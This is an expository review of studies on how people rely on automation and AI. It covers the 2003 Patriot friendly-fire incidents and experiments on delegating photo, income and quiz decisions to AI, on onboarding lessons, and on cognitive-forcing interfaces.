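US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the Army Research Laboratory's investigation of how this happened. Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, had asked for the investigation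 because he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation".

The two attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of the engagements. This figure leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and didn't shoot at, so it isn't the system's error rate for identifying aircraft. But an air defence unit can't accept friendly aircraft as nearly a fifth of its targets, whatever its error rate per aircraft tracked.

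Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had increased the Army's confidence in the system. Hawley quotes a description of the resulting culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Operator training and procedures didn't include this information, and users still believed the system wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but never tested whether they could.

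So the crews' training had created an appraisal error. They had no reason to question a classification because nobody had taught them when it might be wrong. Giving them a single overall performance score might not have helped either, since the system's successes against missiles were little evidence of its ability to recognise friendly aircraft.

Training also gave crews little practice in judging for themselves, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised its "rote drills". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation* that crews learned facts and rules about air defence in the classroom, then practised using the buttons and function keys in a simulator. They had little instruction in the step between, working out what to do from the tactical situation, so the drills taught them to give a particular response to a particular display.

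The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions, and Hawley says that it had reduced both crew experience and training after 1991. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

### The two attacks

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide. They accepted the classification, as their training had encouraged them.

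The attack on the F/A-18 is harder to explain by unquestioning trust. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire immediately. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before an engagement. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

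By then, commanders had become more cautious about the system. Their precaution failed because the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. Training that only lowered trust wouldn't have corrected that, because the director also needed to know how the mode and the launcher settings worked together and to have practised using them under pressure.

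Both attacks are usually cited as misuse, and Hawley calls misuse a major contributor. But it is hard to say whether the crew that fired on the Tornado could have judged the track better than the machine in less than ten seconds with the training they had. Telling the same crew to be suspicious might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have led them to hold fire against a real missile. Crews benefit from distrust only if they can tell which tracks to doubt.

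The Air Force's response shows the risk of simply relying on the system less. After the second attack, it barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Hawley regards it as luck that no more missiles came that Patriot needed to shoot down.

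Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. His analysis is a case study written after the event, with no differently trained crews for comparison, so it can't establish how much each failing contributed. But he had already written an unpublished paper in 1992 warning about heavy reliance on automation in air defence, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

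### The training that Hawley and colleagues proposed

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wanted crews to develop what other researchers call situation-specific trust, relying on the system where it works well and examining its recommendations where it is known to be weak. For this, the Army would have to test the system to its limits, find out why it fails and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results.

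They also endorsed a recommendation by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that training should use confusing scenarios that include events crews haven't been told to expect. Replaying only the errors of 2003 would teach crews to spot those errors, but the next one might look different. Hawley and colleagues therefore wanted each surprise to represent a class of possible failures. They warned that scenarios lose their value after about three uses with the same trainees, who begin to recognise them and act on what they know is coming.

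Trainees would work through these scenarios as deliberate practice, meaning long practice under a coach who corrects specific weaknesses. Afterwards, a review would explain why each decision was good or bad. An operator who shoots down a simulated missile may have judged carefully or may have accepted the system's answer without checking it. A replay of the result wouldn't show which, so the coach has to ask what the operator noticed and why they acted.

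All this takes time. Hawley and colleagues compared the preparation of US Patriot operators with that of Israeli Patriot officers and American air traffic controllers:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The longer periods include supervised experience on the job. The comparison makes the American training look short, but it doesn't show how many errors the extra months prevent, and Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the Israelis or the controllers have found the right length. They also leave open whether trainees should learn on a less automated system first. Someone who has only watched automation work may never learn to notice that it has gone wrong.

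Their proposal to tell crews why Patriot misclassifies tracks might backfire if the Army adopted it carelessly. Cameron students who were given an explanation of an aid's errors relied on it more, even when it was poor, and crews might also find a good technical explanation reassuring. The situation-specific version avoids this if it tells them what signs to look for and what to do when they see them, such as checking a track against other information. Hawley and colleagues doubted whether even well-prepared operators could manage this, and called for more research.

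In 2005 and 2006, the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software. Hawley's team saw the unit complete its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Hawley reports that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent during the test. Because the unit was poorly trained, the test couldn't show whether better training would have prevented these problems.

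By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. But Hawley found that training was not much longer and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they hadn't trained for. A separate project, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, produced a desktop training module to improve the decisions of less experienced crew members.

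### Knowing that the machine is better

Training people to rely more on a machine makes sense only when the machine is known to be better at the work they will give it. The researchers could establish this in the soldier-detection experiments because they knew which slides contained a soldier and could count errors over about 200 slides.

Shorter comparisons are much less reliable. If a student makes errors on 20% of slides and a detector independently makes errors on 10%, the student would match or beat the detector about one time in four over 20 slides, but only about three times in 1,000 over 200 slides. Feedback based on a short trial could therefore create an appraisal error instead of correcting one.

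In air defence, the cases that matter most are also rare, and a machine's record in one setting may not carry over to another. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where Hawley says the traffic was more cluttered and classification mistakes were more likely. But crews had to rely on automation for some tasks, such as defending against many ballistic missiles at once, when operators who distrusted the system could become overwhelmed. Teaching crews to trust Patriot to the same degree in every task would have been wrong for some of those tasks.

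None of the laboratory studies shows how long the effects of training last. An operator who learned last year that a machine made half as many errors as they did may since have forgotten the figures, become more skilled or seen the machine make an obvious mistake. A software update may also have changed the machine's error rate, and the operator would then need new figures before any reminder to rely on it.

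## Deciding item by item: photographs and quiz questions

Error totals help someone who must choose once between a machine's answers and their own. They are less useful when someone can hand over individual items, because that person must also recognise which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) let people choose which of 100 photographs to hand over to an AI, and this improved their results only slightly. Results were much better when the AI chose which photographs to hand over to people.

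### One hundred photographs and a delegate button

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. Participants matched each photograph to one of ten categories, such as "poodle". Every category came with 13 example pictures, so participants didn't need to know its name beforehand. The AI was Inception v3, a mid-2010s image classifier trained on ImageNet.

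Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 50 cents for taking part, 5 cents for each correct answer, and a dollar to anyone whose estimate afterwards of how many images they had got right was within five. One group classified all the images alone. Another group had an extra button among the answers, labelled "Delegate this question to the AI". People who pressed it didn't see the AI's answer, but it counted as theirs and earned them 5 cents if it was right. The researchers told this group how accurate the AI was, but gave nobody feedback on individual images.

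In a third group, the AI decided which images to delegate. It kept the ones it was fairly sure about and passed the rest to a person.

| Who answers | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passes uncertain images to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible combination | 89.9% |

The best possible combination counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right.

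People with the button got about two more images right than people without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have scored 77% with far less work by pressing the button every time.

People also had more to gain from delegating than the AI did. The figures in the table imply that the AI was right on about 64% of the images that people got wrong, while people were right on about 56% of the images that the AI got wrong. Someone who delegated exactly the images they were going to get wrong would have gained 18 points on average. The AI could have gained at most 13 points, and it gained 10. Only three of its 146 human partners lowered its accuracy, although some classified images poorly.

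### The AI's threshold rule

For each image, the classifier gives every category a score between 0 and 1, which works as an estimate of the chance that the category is right. If the highest score is at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise, the image goes to the person, and the person's answer counts. So the AI would keep a picture that it labelled "poodle" with a score of 0.93 and hand over one with a score of 0.48.

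The AI applies the delegation rule with the roles reversed and no cost, handing over an image when it estimates that the person is more likely to be right. Its estimate of the person's chance is crude, because it uses 0.717 for every person and image. Its estimate of its own chance is good, since its highest score for each image averaged 0.769 and it classified 77 of the 100 images correctly.

Besides having a correct average, the scores have to be lower for the images that the AI gets wrong. A classifier that scored every image 0.769 would have the same average but would never delegate anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the ability to give wrong answers lower scores metacognitive sensitivity, and predicts that an AI with more of it can sometimes be a better partner than a more accurate AI with less.

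For example, suppose a person gets 70% of items right, whatever the item. One AI is right 80% of the time and equally confident about every item, so it never passes any to the person, and accuracy stays at 80%. A second AI is right only 75% of the time. It is confident about 70% of the items and gets 90% of those right, but it gets only 40% of the rest right. If it passes the rest to the person, accuracy rises to 84%.

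The exact threshold made little difference in the photograph experiment. Any value from 0.65 to 0.81 kept accuracy above 84%. The rule also helped when the researchers made the task harder by lowering the resolution of the images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people alone scored 48%, but together they reached about 63% with a threshold of 0.50.

However, everyone in the third group classified all 100 images, so nobody received images from the AI. The researchers worked out afterwards which answers the rule would have used. People who saw only the images that were difficult for the AI might concentrate harder, or they might tire sooner. The experiment can't show whether either would happen, which matters for workflows that route medical images in a similar way.

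### Teaching people the same rule

Perhaps people with the button lacked a good strategy. Fügener and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 453 new participants, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Earlier tests suggested that people were more accurate than the AI only on images they rated 4, so the researchers' rule was to keep those and delegate the rest. One group had the button but no advice. The researchers explained the rule to a second group, who could still choose for themselves. For a third group, the computer applied the rule automatically.

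| | Button only | Rule explained | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images delegated | 13.1% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Images classified correctly | 74.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation, but the 1.9-point rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Enforcing it added 2.7 points, which was only just significant. A similar rule had raised the AI's accuracy from 77% to 87%, but neither group of people differed significantly from the AI alone. They did roughly as well as they would have by delegating everything.

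The enforced rule should have raised accuracy more than it did. In the group without advice, people were right on 87% of the images they rated 4 and kept. If people in the enforced-rule group had matched that, and the AI had got its usual 77% of the delegated images right, the group would have reached about 84%. Part of the shortfall probably came from images that are hard for people also tending to be hard for the AI. The rest must have come from images that people rated 4 and got wrong.

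### Poor metaknowledge or aversion to machines?

Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge rather than dislike of the AI. In all three groups, the less certain people were about an image, the more often they delegated it. They also delegated far more once they knew a good rule. If they had disliked the AI, they should have kept images even when they felt unsure. They seemed willing to use it, and acted consistently on what they believed about their own answers.

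Those beliefs were the problem, at least for hard images. The researchers measured each image's difficulty by how many people working alone in the first experiment had classified it correctly. Among the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people got right, people delegated the harder ones more often. The trend line in the first experiment falls from about 18% delegation for an image that 70% of people got right to about 2% for one that everybody got right.

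People delegated the 41 harder images about 18% of the time, whether two thirds of people could classify the image or only a fifth could. Explaining the rule raised this rate to between 50% and 60%, but it still had no significant relation to difficulty. Certainty ratings followed the same pattern, falling as images got harder and then levelling off. So people who applied the rule faithfully still delegated the wrong hard images to the AI.

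People had some idea of what they knew. Among the images that people without advice kept, they were right on 43% of those they gave a confidence rating of 1, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4. But much of this may be because easy pictures are easy to recognise. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people who used AI assistants, also found partial metaknowledge. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating roughly 70–75% of the time. This rate didn't differ significantly between groups that received different kinds of feedback.

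Poor metaknowledge explains why people delegated the wrong images, but it explains less well why they delegated so few. In a later experiment, 289 people, all of whom could delegate, classified only about 54% of the images correctly, counting the ones they gave to the AI. The AI was right on 77% of the same images, but the median participant delegated one image in 100. Even someone who can't tell which images are hard can see that an AI with that record should be given more than that.

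Half of those participants also saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. This feedback showed the AI's advantage but had no detectable effect. Those who saw it delegated 12.4% of images on average, compared with 12.0% for the others, and were hardly more accurate. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. Careless participants may also have ignored the feedback, so this is weak evidence that feedback can't help.

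The group under the enforced rule, whose uncertain images went to the AI automatically, showed another sign of reluctance. Their average certainty on hard images was about 3.2, compared with about 2.8 in the other two groups. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have overstated their certainty to keep images from the AI. If so, a few participants did mind giving up their answers, even though the group as a whole was willing to use the AI.

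An employer would need to know whether their staff delegate almost nothing or delegate readily but choose the wrong items. The feedback and scenario training that Beck and his colleagues used with soldier detection might help the first group, while the second needs a better way to pick items.

### Information about the AI and about the task

To delegate well, a person has to compare the machine's chance of being right with their own. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether information about each would help. They asked 240 people to judge whether 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given each one's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants first chose which of the 12 to delegate to an AI, then judged all 12 themselves, which let the researchers compare their answers with the AI's.

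One group of participants could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute. A third group could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

Information about incomes raised the accuracy of person and AI together by 1.7 points over the control group, and information about the AI raised it by 2.5 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both kinds of information together raised accuracy by 7.2 points, a statistically significant gain.

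People given only one kind of information may have corrected their estimate of one side of the comparison and still guessed at the other. Those who saw the income figures felt better able to judge for themselves, and they delegated 1.8 fewer of the 12 cases than those who saw the AI's record.

The group with both kinds of information delegated only 0.7 more cases than the control group. Even if the AI had been right and the person wrong on every extra case, that would have added less than 6 points, so delegating more can't account for the whole gain. Spitzer and colleagues think people both chose better cases to delegate and judged the remaining cases better themselves, as one might expect of people who can look up income figures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from delegation. The group with both kinds of information also reported more mental effort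 than the control group, which should count as a drawback of delegating.

Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) found something similar with 560 people in *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*. They varied whether participants saw the AI's certainty score and whether participants learned how their decisions turned out. Providing both could improve delegation and joint performance. A certainty score estimates the AI's chance of being right on the current item, while an overall accuracy figure gives only the average.

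Information about the AI also has to concern the right task. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their opinion of an AI from one kind of task to the next. Once the researchers accounted for a participant's own rating, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

This affects what people delegate. In their statistical model, rating the AI 50 points higher multiplies the odds of delegating by about 2.6, while being 50 points more confident in oneself roughly halves them. So a good impression from questions about pictures could lead someone to delegate grammar questions, which the same AI usually got wrong. Each task had just ten questions, so people had little time to correct such an impression.

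Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything. People with a general tendency to trust automation also expected higher accuracy, and this link was stronger.

### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

The people who classified photographs and estimated incomes were online workers who had not been selected for their skill at those tasks. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who were good at their task. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic quiz game, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team also picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge them by how they played.

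The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have surpassed. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of people and AI so that neither would do well alone. A team using a current model on ordinary questions would probably find fewer questions worth answering without it.

Teams in the game made two kinds of decision. The first was whether an agent could answer for them at all, which they decided before seeing its answer. The second was whether to accept the agents' answers after seeing them. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions of the first kind and 1,440 of the second. The 387 include every response to an opening question, even those where a team left its agents as they were. Teams silenced an agent about 150 times.

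### Muting an agent in advance

Each round opened with a question that a moderator read aloud, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and the chance to play a bonus question. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and barred the whole team from answering that question.

An agent that interrupted too early could therefore hurt its team. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at a stated confidence of 90%, but the answer was Christ. Its teammates immediately asked to mute it, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. They could still see its suggestions on bonus questions, so they could use its knowledge without relying on its timing.

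By the researchers' estimates, eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting their agents some of the time than they would have with the agents active throughout. They achieved 79% of the gain available to an ideal team that knew in advance how every agent would play. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its agents would have won.

Teams seldom muted the agent at the best moment. They muted it too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and too early in 18%. The early mutings came too soon by an average of nearly ten questions out of 20. Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If only 18% were early, by about ten questions each, the overall average could not be as much as two questions early.

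A team that mutes an agent late may still have used good judgement. It has to see the agent make mistakes before it has any reason to mute it, while the ideal team knows about those mistakes in advance. One wrong answer is also weak evidence about the next ten. Even a team that used its evidence perfectly would therefore look slow compared with one that had perfect foresight.

Muting is also imprecise, because it covers every remaining question in the game. Players adapted by muting the agents more in games on topics where they were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and leaving them active on literature and military history. Players seemed to know roughly what the agents were good at, even if they couldn't predict single answers.

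### Judging an answer already seen

On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw both agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, higher than the 77.6% a team would have scored by ignoring its own answers and always picking the better of the two agents' answers.

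Teams rarely made harmful mistakes in either direction. When a team's first answer was wrong and an agent offered the right one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When the team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

These players had much better metaknowledge than the people who classified photographs. Among the answers Gor and colleagues used to calculate the two rates, teams had been confident in about 95% of their right answers and unsure of about 82% of their wrong ones. The difference may be due partly to experience and partly to the type of question. People usually know when they can't remember a composer's name, but someone choosing among ten pictured categories can always find one that looks plausible.

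Most of the missed help came from cases where metaknowledge failed. Teams missed the right answer 16.9% of the time when they were confident in a wrong one, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. When one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, though there were only 31 such cases. They may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation.

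The agents' confidence scores were little help in choosing between them. When teams relied on the scores, they were right only about half the time, partly because a score of 90% from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. But teams did learn which agent to believe when two disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end.

That is a far larger effect than feedback had on people classifying photographs. The quiz players wanted to win, discussed each decision and could read the agents' reasons, any of which might explain the difference. The rounds also had different themes, so some of the improvement could be due to differences in the questions.

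Seeing a machine's answer can also make people worse at recognising what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with the AI available almost never did, whether they asked for its advice or were shown it automatically. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without the AI, and were nearly twice as confident.

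The quiz teams had some protection against this because they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the agents' answers. The agents were also right more often than not, so it usually made sense for an unsure team to accept their advice. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the AI less and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without an AI.

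## Teaching where an AI fails, and making people think before they accept its advice

The quiz teams had to learn which AI agent to believe by watching the agents play, and they lost points while they learned. Training could instead teach people an AI's weak spots before they start work, or an interface could make them consider each case for themselves before they accept the AI's answer. Most remedies for overreliance take one of these two approaches, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Both make people think more, so their results are evidence about whether overthinking is the problem.

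### Learning from nine examples

Hussein Mozannar, David Sontag and their colleagues at MIT call this kind of training "onboarding", comparing it to a class people might take before operating a machine. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag assumed that people decide whether to trust an AI on a new case by recalling similar cases, and fall back on their prior expectations when they have seen none. If so, a few well-chosen examples could improve many later decisions.

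They tested this with 150 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 workers first went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and looked at two contrasting questions that showed where the lesson stopped applying. They then wrote a rule for themselves, for example that the AI was good at questions about musicians.

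Trained workers scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit, and untrained workers scored 57.6. The untrained workers had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trained workers did better on the questions they kept (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on the ones they handed over (50.7 against 57.8).

Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote the right rules. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. Learning the right rules may have helped them, but people who read carefully enough to work out the rules might have scored higher anyway.

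### Finding the rules automatically

Half the workers had drawn the wrong lessons, so the next version gave people the rules. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called IntegrAI that finds the rules and puts them into words.

The program starts with data on how people behave without training. Some people do the task alone, which shows where they go wrong. Others do it with the AI, which shows when they choose to use its answer. For each case, it compares the person's answer with the AI's to work out which would have been better to use.

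The program then looks for groups of similar cases in which people make the wrong choice. A separate model converts each case into a long list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, like neighbouring towns on a map. A group consists of all the cases within a certain distance of a central point. The program tries out different centres and distances, with either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI" as the rule, and looks for the largest gain:

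gain = *errors under present habits* − *errors if everyone follows the rule*

Suppose people get 30 of 100 night-time pictures wrong, mostly because they ignore the AI, and would get 18 wrong if they always used it. The rule "use the AI at night" then has a gain of 12 fewer errors. If the AI often fails on some group of pictures but people already ignore it there, a rule about that group has no gain, so the program doesn't teach it.

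A group must also be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases must call for the same choice. In one test, each group had to contain 1% to 20% of all cases, and at least 80% of the group had to call for the same choice. After finding a group, the program searches for the errors that would remain if people followed that group's rule.

A language model then describes each group. It receives descriptions of 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a sentence that separates them. The program finds the outside case that fits this sentence best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new sentence. One group consisted of night-time pictures of highways without cars. The first description didn't mention that there were no cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the program added a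 busy city street as a counterexample and repeated the process, the description became a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

Training begins with practice and a card of facts about the AI. In an experiment on spotting traffic lights, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% on average but 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights. Each lesson then covers one group of cases. The trainee answers an example while seeing the AI's output, then learns whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see the description of the group, the rule, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

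### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks with people recruited online. In one, participants judged whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 pictures under each condition. In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some groups also saw a recommendation beside the AI's answer, with the rule and description for that kind of case.

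| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain. Everyone had seen the card, so the gain came from the lessons.

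It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples with feedback but never saw descriptions or rules, and scored 80.4%. The researchers point out that this wasn't significantly better than having no lessons. But the full lessons beat it by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

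The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI, GPT-3.5, scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, so there was less to gain from teaching people when to ignore it. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, which often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a note that the question lacked information. Participants could use these clues without training.

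On exam questions, participants were 5 points less accurate with recommendations but no lessons than with the AI alone, and they took about 6 seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and on traffic lights the same kind of recommendation went with slightly higher accuracy. So there is only weak evidence that untrained people do worse with recommendations, and no good evidence that recommendations can replace training.

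### Knowing that the AI is weak and knowing what to do about it

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. They found that GPT-3.5 had weak subjects that people could learn, but IntegrAI described such weaknesses poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched known weak spots, its descriptions averaged about 2.9 across seven tests. GPT-4o's descriptions averaged about 3.6 when it was simply given the wrong answers and asked what they had in common.

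They also thought accuracy was the wrong way to measure what people had learned. In their own experiment, 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted the AI's failures better the second time. No group repeated the questions without the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

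The lessons also made participants worse at predicting the AI's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A true statement about an AI's weaknesses can therefore make decisions worse if people can't tell which cases it covers.

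Predicting an AI's failures isn't enough to delegate well, because the person may be even more likely to get those cases wrong. Stringham and colleagues treated a subject as worth teaching if the AI got at least a third of its questions wrong. An AI at that threshold is right 67% of the time, while people answering exam questions on their own were right 53% of the time. Someone of average ability who learned to avoid the AI on that subject would lose about 14 percentage points of accuracy. IntegrAI compares the AI with people before it chooses a rule, so it is less likely to advise people against using an AI that does better than they do, though a rule based on average performance can still be wrong for an expert or a beginner.

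### When the model changes

Lessons about where an AI fails are specific to one model. Stringham and colleagues looked for weak spots in school mathematics across 49 skills. By their threshold, GPT-3.5 was weak at five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o was weak at one, which accounted for 11.2%. So someone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would still have needed at most one of the five lessons. Newer models have since overtaken both, and anyone still following lessons from 2023 would probably avoid using AI for tasks it now does well.

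An outdated lesson about where an AI fails can lower accuracy by more than it once raised it. Suppose one kind of case makes up 20% of someone's work, and they get 60% of these cases right while the AI gets 40%. Learning to handle these cases themselves raises their overall accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with always using the AI. If an update brings the AI to 90% on these cases, continuing to handle them themselves lowers overall accuracy by 6 points compared with always using the AI.

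Mozannar and colleagues recognised in 2021 that people have to update their picture of an AI whenever it changes. A company using IntegrAI could reuse its records of how people perform alone and test the new model on the same cases. But it would need new data on when people choose to use the AI, because users of the old version will have formed habits. It would also have to retrain everyone. None of these experiments retested trained people after an update, so they don't show how readily people unlearn a rule.

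### Making people answer first, wait or ask

An interface that makes people think about each case doesn't rely on a list of the AI's weak spots, which an update can make outdated. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and was right 75% of the time. In one design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in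 the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately. In every design, the suggestion came with an explanation that gave each replacement's estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. Another group worked without the AI.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% who found it without any AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

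Forcing had almost no effect on accuracy across all questions, which suggests that it also led people to reject good advice. The researchers don't report accuracy on the questions where the AI was right, but it can be estimated from the other figures:

| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong (a quarter of questions) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
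| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

By this estimate, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a better or worse AI, forcing would help overall only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The effects would probably change, since people might learn to trust a better AI, but forcing helps less as the AI's errors become rarer.

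This experiment offers some of the best support for the advice not to overthink. People who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, 18 percentage points more often than those who were made to think first. But participants couldn't have known in advance that accepting everything would work better. And when one wrong acceptance does serious damage, an employer might give up some correct answers to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

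### Who benefited, and who minded

Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. A fully correct answer included both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort more. The rise among those who enjoy it less, from 3% to 6%, wasn't statistically significant. But both halves improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. The people who enjoy effort less seem to have noticed the AI's mistake nearly as often, but had more trouble choosing the best replacement.

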